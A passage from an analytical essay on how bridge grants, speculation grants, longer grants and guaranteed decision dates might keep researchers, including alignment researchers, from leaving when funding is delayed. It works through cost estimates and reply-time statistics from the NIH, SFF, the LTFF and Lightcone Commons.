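This assumes that the NIH eventually renews every grant, as it did in the study, and that nobody repays the fund. If every laboratory repaid its bridge grant from the renewed grant, the fund would spend almost nothing beyond administrative costs, but each laboratory would have $15,000 less to spend later.

A real fund has to decide before it knows which renewals will succeed. Suppose that only the successful ones repay, and that a bridge to any other laboratory prevents no departures. Then:

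cost per departure avoided = $246,000 × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of bridged laboratories whose renewals succeed. If p is one in five, the fund pays out $75,000 for five bridges and gets $15,000 back. The net cost is $60,000 to prevent 0.061 departures, or nearly $1 million per departure prevented.

Tham and colleagues put the success rate for renewal applications at about one in five, but NCI's own table shows about one in three. NIGMS (2015), the NIH institute that funds basic biomedical research, reports higher rates for some groups of grants first awarded between 2004 and 2007. Success rates are lower for scientists whom the NIH calls "at risk," who have held a major NIH grant but will have none next year unless they win another. According to NIH (2026), 17 percent of those who applied for a new R01-type grant in 2025 got one, down from 24 percent in 2024.

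| Whom the fund bridges | Share who get the later grant | Cost per departure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for renewal at NCI, 2024 | 35% (145 of 419) | $465,000 |
| Applicants for renewal at NCI, 2025 | 32% (148 of 464) | $525,000 |
| Established investigators at NIGMS | 46% | $289,000 |
| New investigators with a first NIGMS grant | 36% | $437,000 |
| "At risk" investigators seeking a new grant, 2025 | 17% (1,475 of 8,740) | $1.2 million |

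The NIGMS rates are not directly comparable to NCI's. They cover all grants, including those whose holders never applied for renewal, so they understate applicants' success rate. They also count renewals that succeeded only after a revision, perhaps long after a three-month bridge would have ended.

The NIH's overall success rates would be misleading here because they combine renewals with new proposals. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a rate of 13 percent for R01-type applications. At the National Cancer Institute in 2025, about 32 percent of renewals succeeded, compared with 8 percent of new applications.

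For ordinary renewals, a cost of $300,000 to $500,000 per departure avoided therefore seems more realistic than $1 million. That is still a lot to spend to keep one trainee, but Tham and colleagues found that the effect of a gap on employment lasted at least five years. At $465,000, the fund would pay about $93,000 for each of those years, on top of the person's salary. The fund would also get research from all the trainees it pays during the bridge, including those who would have stayed anyway.

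The fund could reduce the cost to about $27,000 per departure avoided, according to the formula, if it supported only renewals with a 90 percent chance of success. It could identify these from review scores, since a scientist with an excellent score can be fairly confident of renewal. But that scientist's staff may also be less worried and less likely to leave, so the bridge might prevent fewer departures than the formula assumes.

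Bridging a whole laboratory costs more than bridging a single trainee, but it may be slightly better value. The median laboratory with one R01 spent about $14,000 a month on labor, so three months' pay would cost $42,000. Tham and colleagues counted everyone paid during the year before the grant expired, about seven people per laboratory. A gap raises each person's chance of leaving by an average of 3 percentage points, so the bridge would cost about $200,000 per departure avoided if nobody repays, compared with $246,000 for trainees alone. The comparison is rough because the spending figure is a median and the staff figure is an average. These costs per departure double if a bridge prevents only half the departures that a gap would otherwise cause.

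### Early money for alignment groups

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes speculation grants, which work as advances on its main round. About 40 people, called speculators, can each recommend grants from a budget that is typically $400,000. According to SFF, their combined budgets had grown from $4 million to about $20 million by February 2025. Jaan Tallinn provides all of the money.

SFF subtracts the early grant from whatever the main round later recommends:

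further payment = max(0, Z − Y)

Here Y is the speculation grant and Z is the total that the main round recommends. A group that receives $50,000 early and is later recommended for $120,000 gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the group keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more, so the donor takes the risk. The deduction can also apply across programs. SFF reports that in one past round, speculation grants had already covered part of what a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, recommended.

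Speculators have a reason to choose well because their budgets depend partly on how the next round's evaluators judge their grants. In SFF's example, a speculator, Alice, starts with $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The evaluators judge it to be as valuable as $33,000 spent on the best opportunity in the round. Tallinn has decided to add three times the judged value of speculation grants back to speculators' budgets, so Alice gets $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. Without the tripling, she would have ended up with $183,000.

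The system rewards Alice for predicting what the evaluators will like, but not directly for noticing that one group will lose its staff in three weeks while another has enough money for a year. The evaluators could take this into account, but they judge the grant when the need is no longer urgent.

A speculation grant also guarantees a group a place in the main round, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. For most groups, it is therefore more like the first stage of the application process than emergency help. It still has some of the benefits of a bridge grant, since a group can start spending the money while the evaluators deliberate.

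But applicants can't count on getting the money by a particular date. SFF says a speculation grant can come as soon as a week after the request or after the round's deadline, and it sets no time limit. Independent researchers, who are among the people most likely to need a bridge grant, cannot apply without a fiscal sponsor.

Lightcone Commons has a similar system of direct grants. A donor gives a trusted person, called a grantor, a budget to spend without waiting for the next quarterly round. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project succeeds in the round, the first $10,000 it wins goes back into the grantor's budget. Lightcone Commons also encourages donors to partly reimburse grantors whose projects narrowly miss out, which makes it less costly for grantors to support borderline projects that need money quickly.

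Direct grants were limited in the first round. Lightcone Commons eventually aims to pay most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. It can also provide fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, which would make these grants easier for independent researchers to use than SFF's. There are no public figures yet on how often either program's early grants kept someone in the field.

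Both programs protect applicants against slow decisions much better than against a shortage of money. Tallinn pays for SFF's speculation grants as well as its main round, so a fall in his wealth could shrink both at once. Direct grants likewise depend on donors who take part in Lightcone Commons.

### An advance on a six-month grant

Advances work less well when grants are short. Three months is only 5 percent of a five-year R01, but at the example fund a three-month advance would cost $17,500, half of the usual $35,000 grant. A researcher who spent it while waiting would have only three months' pay left when the fund approved her, and would have to start her next application almost at once. The advance would only delay her gap in pay. To remove it, the fund would have to give her nine months' pay in total, or $52,500.

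Suppose the example fund takes three months to decide, and advances $17,500 to each of the 20 applicants who look strongest on a first reading. If 15 of them later win grants, the fund deducts the advances from those grants. The other five advances cost it $87,500, as much as two and a half grants. That money pays for 15 months of work in total, but the five projects stop halfway unless someone else funds the rest.

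In return, the 15 winners do not have to wait without pay, and fewer of them are likely to take other jobs. This matters most for people who would be hard to replace, such as experienced researchers with teams.

### Do bridges protect weak projects and slow funders?

Bridge grants can prolong projects that should end. If two-thirds of renewals fail, a fund that bridges every project will give two-thirds of its grants to projects that reviewers later reject. A postdoc on one of these projects might have done better to start looking for a job three months earlier. But three months' pay also gives her time to find one, which the costing above counts as zero benefit. The harm to science from a badly chosen bridge is also limited, because the pay lasts for a fixed period.

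A fast decision by one person will sometimes be wrong. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* cautions that individuals choose these grants without a committee, and that their choices may not match the fund's long-term vision. It also warns that a poor evaluation in the later round can hurt the reputation of both the group and the speculator. A researcher who urgently needs money may have to take that risk.

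Bridge grants might also let funders be slow, though there is little evidence that they do. A funder has less reason to hurry if a university or another donor pays the salaries during a delay. But much of the delay at the NIH begins with a late federal budget, which NIH staff cannot speed up. SFF has both early grants and a slow main round, but that does not show that one caused the other.

A slow funder would have a stronger incentive to decide quickly if it paid for the bridge grant without deducting it from the later grant, because each month of delay would leave it less money for other projects. If it deducts the bridge grant, the successful applicant bears much of the cost of waiting.

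### Would longer grants work better?

A longer grant prevents gaps by making renewals less frequent, but professors seem to care much more about a grant's size than its length. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 professors at major American research universities. They asked each professor to imagine a donor offering a choice between a grant of a stated value lasting two to five years and another lasting six to ten years. The professor then said how large the longer grant would need to be for the two to be equally attractive.

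On average, the first grant was worth $782,000 over 3.5 years. The professors wanted about $607,000 for a grant lasting eight years. From these answers, Myers and Tham estimated that a typical professor would give up about $57,000, or 7 percent of the average grant, for one extra year. The professors valued a 1 percent increase in money about three and a half times as much as a 1 percent increase in duration. When Myers and Tham left out the tenth of professors most willing to trade money for time, the estimate for an extra year fell to about $34,000.

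Job security may still matter to scientists. In the experiment, an extra year gave professors more time to spend a fixed sum, with no extra pay for their staff. Stretching $782,000 from 3.5 years to eight would cut annual spending from about $223,000 to $98,000, too little to keep the same team. The experiment also did not include the postdocs and technicians whose jobs depend on such grants.

Independent alignment researchers might value duration more than these professors did. Myers and Tham's model predicts that people value money less, relative to duration, when they are more averse to risk or find it harder to raise funds elsewhere, and the paper's data support this. But the model also predicts that people value money more when they personally benefit from the grant, for example through their salaries, so it does not settle whether independent researchers would value duration more.

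Longer grants may not make research much bolder either. In a second experiment, they made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not their untenured colleagues. Someone who must find another job in two years may not feel free to take risks just because one grant lasts a year longer. Longer grants also led both groups to put less emphasis on working quickly.

In 2015 the NIH introduced a grant called MIRA, which offered more time but less money, partly to keep laboratories from suddenly losing their funding. NIGMS (2024) later found that the median MIRA is larger than the median R01 for established investigators. However, a scientist who chose one MIRA over two R01s could still have less money in total, and would not have a second R01 to rely on when the MIRA came up for renewal.

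Paying for several years in advance protects researchers against late installments, but it can sharply reduce the number of new grants at first. Suppose a funder spends $40 million a year on four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. It can start 10 grants each year while it pays for 30 older ones. If it switches to paying for each new grant in full at the start, it still owes $30 million on the older grants in the first year, and the remaining $10 million pays for only 2.5 new ones. The number rises to 5 in the second year and 7.5 in the third, and returns to 10 in the fourth. Over the first three years, the funder makes 15 fewer grants than it would have under the old schedule.

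Something like this seems to have happened in 2025, when the NIH paid for more grants in advance. This made the winners more secure, but the number of new and renewed R01-type awards fell by 22 percent, from 7,000 to 5,471, even though total spending on such grants rose by 4 percent. The NIH says advance payment probably explains part of the fall. The success rate dropped from 18.7 to 13 percent, partly because applications also rose by 12 percent.

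A small alignment fund could lengthen its grants more easily. The example fund makes 60 six-month grants a year, in two rounds, and supports 30 people at any time. If it instead made 15 one-year grants of $70,000 in each round, it would eventually support the same number of people, and each would face one grant ending a year instead of two. On the NIH figures, with a gap after one ending in five and a 6.1-point effect, the expected number of people lost to gaps would fall from about 0.7 a year to 0.4. The fund would keep roughly one more person every three years without raising its annual budget.

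To award year-long grants, the fund would have to commit all the pay before seeing any results, and it could support only half as many applicants in each round. Six months may still be better for a newcomer with an untested idea, but a year's funding for someone whose first grant went well avoids a gap that the fund might otherwise have to bridge.

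## Would a guaranteed decision date keep more researchers?

A guaranteed decision date would probably keep a few researchers who now take other jobs while they wait. No study seems to have tested this, or to have linked faster decisions to people staying in a job, a field or research. The case for a guaranteed date therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how people choose between a job and a grant. A date doesn't provide income during the wait, so it mainly helps applicants who could afford to wait if they knew how long it would be.

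### A job offer that lapses in 60 days

Suppose a researcher applies for a grant on the day a software company offers her a job. She would rather have the grant, but the company gives her 60 days to reply. If she knew that the fund would answer before then, she could wait at no risk and take the job only if the fund said no. If she has no date, she may reach day 60 without an answer, and someone with rent to pay will then usually take the job.

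The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) reply times give a rough idea of how often this would happen. Bergal and colleagues reported a median wait of 29 days, and Bergal put the mean at 54. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, often fits waiting times that include a few very long delays. The median sets the middle of the curve, and the two figures together set its spread:

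σ = √(2 × ln(54 ÷ 29)) ≈ 1.12

Day 60 is then ln(60 ÷ 29) ÷ 1.12, or about 0.65, standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so about 26 percent of applicants would still have no answer when the job offer lapsed. One in ten would wait more than 120 days, and one in 20 would wait about six months or longer.

The fit is only illustrative, because the median and mean cover different periods. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which EA Funds also ran, reported a median of 27 days and a mean of 42 for a single period. By the same calculation, about 20 percent of its applicants would still have been waiting after day 60. The LTFF's true share may have been closer to 20 percent.

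On this curve, a long wait also doesn't mean that the answer is near. A new applicant has a 51 percent chance of hearing within 30 days, but someone who has already waited 60 days has only a 40 percent chance of hearing within the next 30. An extra month from the software company would therefore probably not solve her problem.

### On day 60 or by day 60?

A fund could promise to answer everyone on day 60, or to answer each person as soon as it can and no later than day 60. The table compares both promises with the fitted curve.

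| | No promise | Everyone on day 60 | Everyone by day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by day 14 | 26% | 0% | 26% |
| Answered by day 30 | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| Answered by day 60 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Answered by day 120 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Average wait | 54 days | 60 days | 33 days |

If the fund answers everyone on day 60, about three-quarters of applicants wait longer than they would have without the guarantee, and the average wait rises by six days. But no one waits more than 60 days, and everyone can plan around the date from the start.

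A single fixed decision date can hurt a researcher whose job offer expires before it. If her offer expires on day 45, she has a 65 percent chance of hearing in time from a fund that promises no date, but no chance with one that answers every applicant on day 60. With the second fund, her best hope is to ask the employer for 15 more days. Employers will probably agree to a definite date more readily than to an open-ended delay, but this is a guess.

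Promising an answer by day 60 is better for applicants, who still get the quick replies but avoid the long waits. It is harder for the fund, which has to finish its slowest quarter of cases much sooner than it does now.

### What the promise demands of the funder

Cutting the LTFF's average wait from 54 days to 33 would take about 180 hours of extra work, once. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, or 2.4 a day. By Little's law, the number of open applications equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait, so the fund would have had about 130 open at once with a 54-day wait and about 80 with a 33-day wait. To clear the difference, it would have to decide about 50 more applications than it received, at three and a half hours each. Afterward, its usual staff could maintain the shorter wait as long as they decided applications as fast as they arrived.

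A 60-day guarantee would be hard to keep because applications come in bursts. After FTX collapsed, the LTFF's applications rose to 90 a month. At that rate, a fund with enough staff to decide 73 a month (878 a year) would fall behind by 17 a month. It could decide about 144 applications in 60 days, so once it had more than 144 open, some applicants would wait longer than that. If it started with 80 open applications, it would reach that point in about four months.

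The fund could prevent this by paying for about 60 more hours of evaluation a month, a third of a full-time job. In quiet months, it would pay for time it did not need. Without the extra staff, it must either miss guaranteed decision dates or cut the time it spends on each application from 3.5 hours to about 2.8.

For most proposals, a slightly shorter review may do little harm, because reviewers disagree about the middling ones even when they have plenty of time. The danger is greater for unusual projects that need a specialist's opinion or could cause damage. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that a grant round run through a popular blog chose 42 winners from 654 applications and turned down many good ideas, in some cases because the evaluators could not study them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them.

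If a funder hasn't finished evaluating an application by the guaranteed date, rejecting it is the safer choice. A strict deadline could lead the fund to reject some applicants it would have accepted later, and so lose some of the researchers the guarantee was meant to keep. This is the main reason to doubt that a guarantee would help when a fund has no spare staff.

### Have funders kept their promises?

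Fast Grants shows how quickly a funder can decide. The economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the biologist Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research, and it promised decisions within 48 hours. They wrote in 2021 that they had expected a few hundred applications at most and received about 4,000 within a week. They made the first round of grants within 48 hours and later rounds within two weeks. Those times are for successful applications only. Because the program served mainly scientists who already had posts, it is better evidence about speed than about attrition.

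In June 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, opened Lightspeed Grants with a budget of $5 million. Lightcone planned to answer applicants reliably in less than 60 days, and offered a 14-day process to those who explained why they needed a faster response. Oliver Habryka, who launched the program, argued that slow decisions are especially hard on small experiments, because someone with an idea may wait months for money to try it, then months more for money to continue after the trial goes well. His eventual goal was to send most answers within two weeks. Lightcone does not seem to have published how long applicants waited.

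Public agencies set targets more often than guarantees. The US National Science Foundation has aimed to answer at least 75 percent of applicants within six months, and by its own reports it met or nearly met this target in most years of the 2010s. Such a target is useful for managing an agency, but the agency can meet it while a quarter of applicants wait indefinitely. On the fitted curve, the LTFF would have nearly met a target of answering 75 percent of applicants within 60 days while one in 20 waited about half a year.

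The most relevant recent test is Lightcone Commons, a pooled donor round that Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026. It promised to announce recommendations by roughly October 22 for applications made by August 22. By mid-November it had reported on its website that the first round's grants were decided, so any delay was at most about three weeks. That is a good result for a new program with several donors, but a three-week delay would have mattered a great deal to an applicant whose job offer expired on October 23.

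Its next decision date is less clear. At launch, Lightcone Commons said that anyone who applied after August 22 would hear by about January 22, 2027. In mid-November, the list of common questions on *Apply*, its page for new applicants, gave no deadline or decision date and said only that evaluators would consider proposals "once the round begins." The January date may still stand, but a new applicant reading that page could not plan around it.

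The Transformative AI Fund set no target for reply times at launch, and EA Funds wants donors and applicants to judge the fund by its quarterly reports instead. The first report, due before the end of 2026, had apparently not appeared by early December. It would be most useful if it gave the share of applicants who waited more than 60 days for an answer, including those still waiting.

A fund that will be late can still limit the harm by naming a new date. In November 2026 the Social Web Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open social networks, was struggling to handle the large number of applications to a small grant program. It wrote to the applicants, and Prodromou (2026) posted in *Fediverse Multimedia Grants Update* that a final decision would most likely come early the following week. The message probably took a few minutes to write, and it gave each applicant a rough date to show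 an employer.

### Rounds or rolling applications?

Funding rounds make it easy to promise a decision date, but they usually make applicants wait longer. At Lightcone Commons, someone who applied on August 22 could expect an answer in 61 days, while someone who applied a day later would wait 152 days, until January 22. If people apply at a steady rate and the rounds are three months apart, the average wait is about 107 days, twice the LTFF's mean under rolling applications.

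Some of that difference is avoidable. An applicant who knows the calendar can spend the weeks before the deadline improving the proposal or finishing a pilot, then apply just before it and wait two months. Knowing the calendar does little for people whose plans change suddenly, such as a researcher whose laboratory closes in September, after an August deadline.

Rounds also concentrate the work. A fund with four rounds and the LTFF's 878 applications a year would have about 220 to assess per round, which would take 770 hours. To finish within two months, it would need the equivalent of 2.3 full-time evaluators, compared with 1.5 if the applications arrived evenly all year. But the evaluators would have every third month free, which suits people with other jobs.

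When a round attracts too many applications, applicants may still get decisions on time, but each application gets less attention. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, evaluators were each expected to spend about 30 hours and had more than 200 applications to consider, which is about nine minutes per application if divided evenly. At least one evaluator spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time.

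Lightcone Commons deals with this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. Evaluators can expect to spend at least 20 to 30 hours on each round, after a longer introduction to the process. Specialists can use that time better, but a proposal on a subject that none of them follows may get very little scrutiny before the decision.

The two systems can be combined. A fund could accept applications at any time, screen them within two weeks, and decide on the rest on a fixed date each month. Most rejected applicants would then hear quickly. UK AISI used a similar first screen for the Alignment Project, asking only shortlisted applicants for full proposals. If evaluating each batch took a month, applicants who passed the screen would wait one to two months, about 45 days on average. The fund would have to meet more often and would have fewer proposals to compare at each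 meeting.

Some applicants also get an answer between rounds through Lightcone Commons' direct grants, but the quarterly date is the only one everyone can plan around.

### What makes a date binding?

A funder that misses a promised decision date usually faces only complaints. Few applicants will protest loudly, because they rarely have a contract and may want to apply again. In 2023, for example, the LTFF routinely missed its promise of a decision within eight weeks but left the promise on its website.

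A promised decision date is more reliable if the people who promise it also have the power to decide. In Australia, the education minister used to approve the grants that the Australian Research Council recommended. Applicants for the council's main project grants for 2022 did not learn the results until December 24, 2021, a week before the funding year began. Adding reviewers would not have shortened a delay in the minister's office. A new minister later told the council to announce its results on a set timetable, and a 2024 law gave the council's board the power to approve most grants.

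Donors can cause the same problem in a pooled round. At Lightcone Commons, a round ends only when every donor has approved the final list, and a change by one donor allows all the others to reconsider, so one hesitant donor could in principle delay the decision for every applicant. Habryka has said that he would arrange a compromise or, if necessary, remove a donor from the round. This protects the decision date, provided he is willing to remove a major donor.

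Donors on Lightcone Commons commit to sending the money within two months of the final decision, and the platform bars anyone who misses that deadline from all future rounds. It has announced no comparable penalty for late recommendations.

A fund could penalize itself for delays by paying applicants, say, $500 for each week an answer is overdue. With 10 overdue applications, it would lose $5,000 a week, and after seven weeks it would have paid out $35,000, the size of one of the example fund's grants. Managers would have a strong reason to clear the queue, but also to reject difficult cases just before the deadline. The payments would also leave less money for future applicants. A public record of late answers would be a milder and cheaper penalty, and donors could use it to decide where to give.

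The fund also needs a rule for cases it can't finish by the guaranteed date. It could approve the proposal subject to a legal check, or say that the proposal is good enough but the money has run out. It could also tell the applicant that it needs another three weeks, but only once. Each of these gives her more information than silence. If the fund can postpone as often as it likes, however, she is as uncertain as she was without a guaranteed date.

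### A decision is not a payment

A decision date ends the uncertainty about whether a researcher will be funded, but she can still run out of money before the first payment. Successful applicants to Lightcone Commons' first round could expect their money within a month of the announcement, or later if they lived outside the United States. Someone who applied on August 22 might have been paid around November 22, three months after applying. If a donor had taken the full two months to pay, the applicant would have waited four months.

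The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have had a similar delay. Its median time to answer an application was 27 days, while its median turnaround for paid grants was 57 days. These medians cover different groups of applicants, so the 30-day difference is only a rough measure of the time between approval and payment.

Much of the work after a funding decision is hard to skip. The organizers of an early effective altruism grant program expected to spend another 100 hours on one group of grantees, mostly finding them mentors and complying with financial regulations, according to *Effective Altruism Grants project update*. A fund could shorten the delay after a decision by collecting bank details and checking applicants' legal status during review. Some of that effort would be wasted on applicants the fund later rejected, so starting early makes most sense for those on a shortlist.

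The researcher with the 60-day job offer mainly needs the decision. If she has three months' savings, she can turn the company down after a firm yes on day 59, even if the money arrives on day 120. A decision date alone would not keep someone with one month's savings, because she also needs an early payment. A funder should therefore promise both a decision date and a payment date, and say what could still stop the payment after a yes.

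### How many people would a date keep?

A rough estimate for a fund like the LTFF starts with the 263 grants it made in the year to March 2023. Suppose that one in ten of the people it wanted to fund held a job offer that would lapse on day 60, and that all of them would take the job if they had heard nothing:

263 × 0.1 × 0.26 ≈ 7 people a year

If a full-time evaluator costs $120,000 a year, the extra third of a job needed to keep the promise would cost $40,000, or about $6,000 for each person kept. The one-in-ten figure is a guess. If only one in 100 held such an offer, the cost would be about $60,000 per person, which may still be worth paying for an experienced researcher.

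The estimate could be too high for other reasons. Some of those seven would have taken jobs on safety teams and stayed in the field, and some would have asked the fund to hurry. Extra staff would not prevent every long delay, since the LTFF's managers blamed some on legal complications and faulty software. But the estimate leaves out people who never apply because they cannot plan around an unknown date. It also omits the benefit to rejected applicants, who could start looking for other work sooner.

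The NIH study found that short funding gaps did at least as much harm as long ones. This is the best indirect evidence, and it suggests that a firm decision date could keep some researchers. But newcomers waiting for a first grant may behave differently from staff whose grants have run out.

A fund could test this by giving a guaranteed decision date to a random half of its applicants and its usual vague estimate to the rest. To be fair to the second group, it would have to avoid delaying their decisions to meet the first group's dates. If 10 percent of approved applicants normally dropped out before accepting and the guarantee halved that rate, the fund would need about 860 approved applicants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The LTFF made only about 820 grants in its entire existence, so several funders would have to take part.

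Funders could immediately start collecting a simpler figure, the number of winners who no longer want their grants. Astral Codex Ten emailed its 42 winners to ask whether they still wanted theirs, and 40 had replied when it published the results, though some of them may have said no. Every funder could ask the same question and publish how many people said no, why, and how long they had waited.
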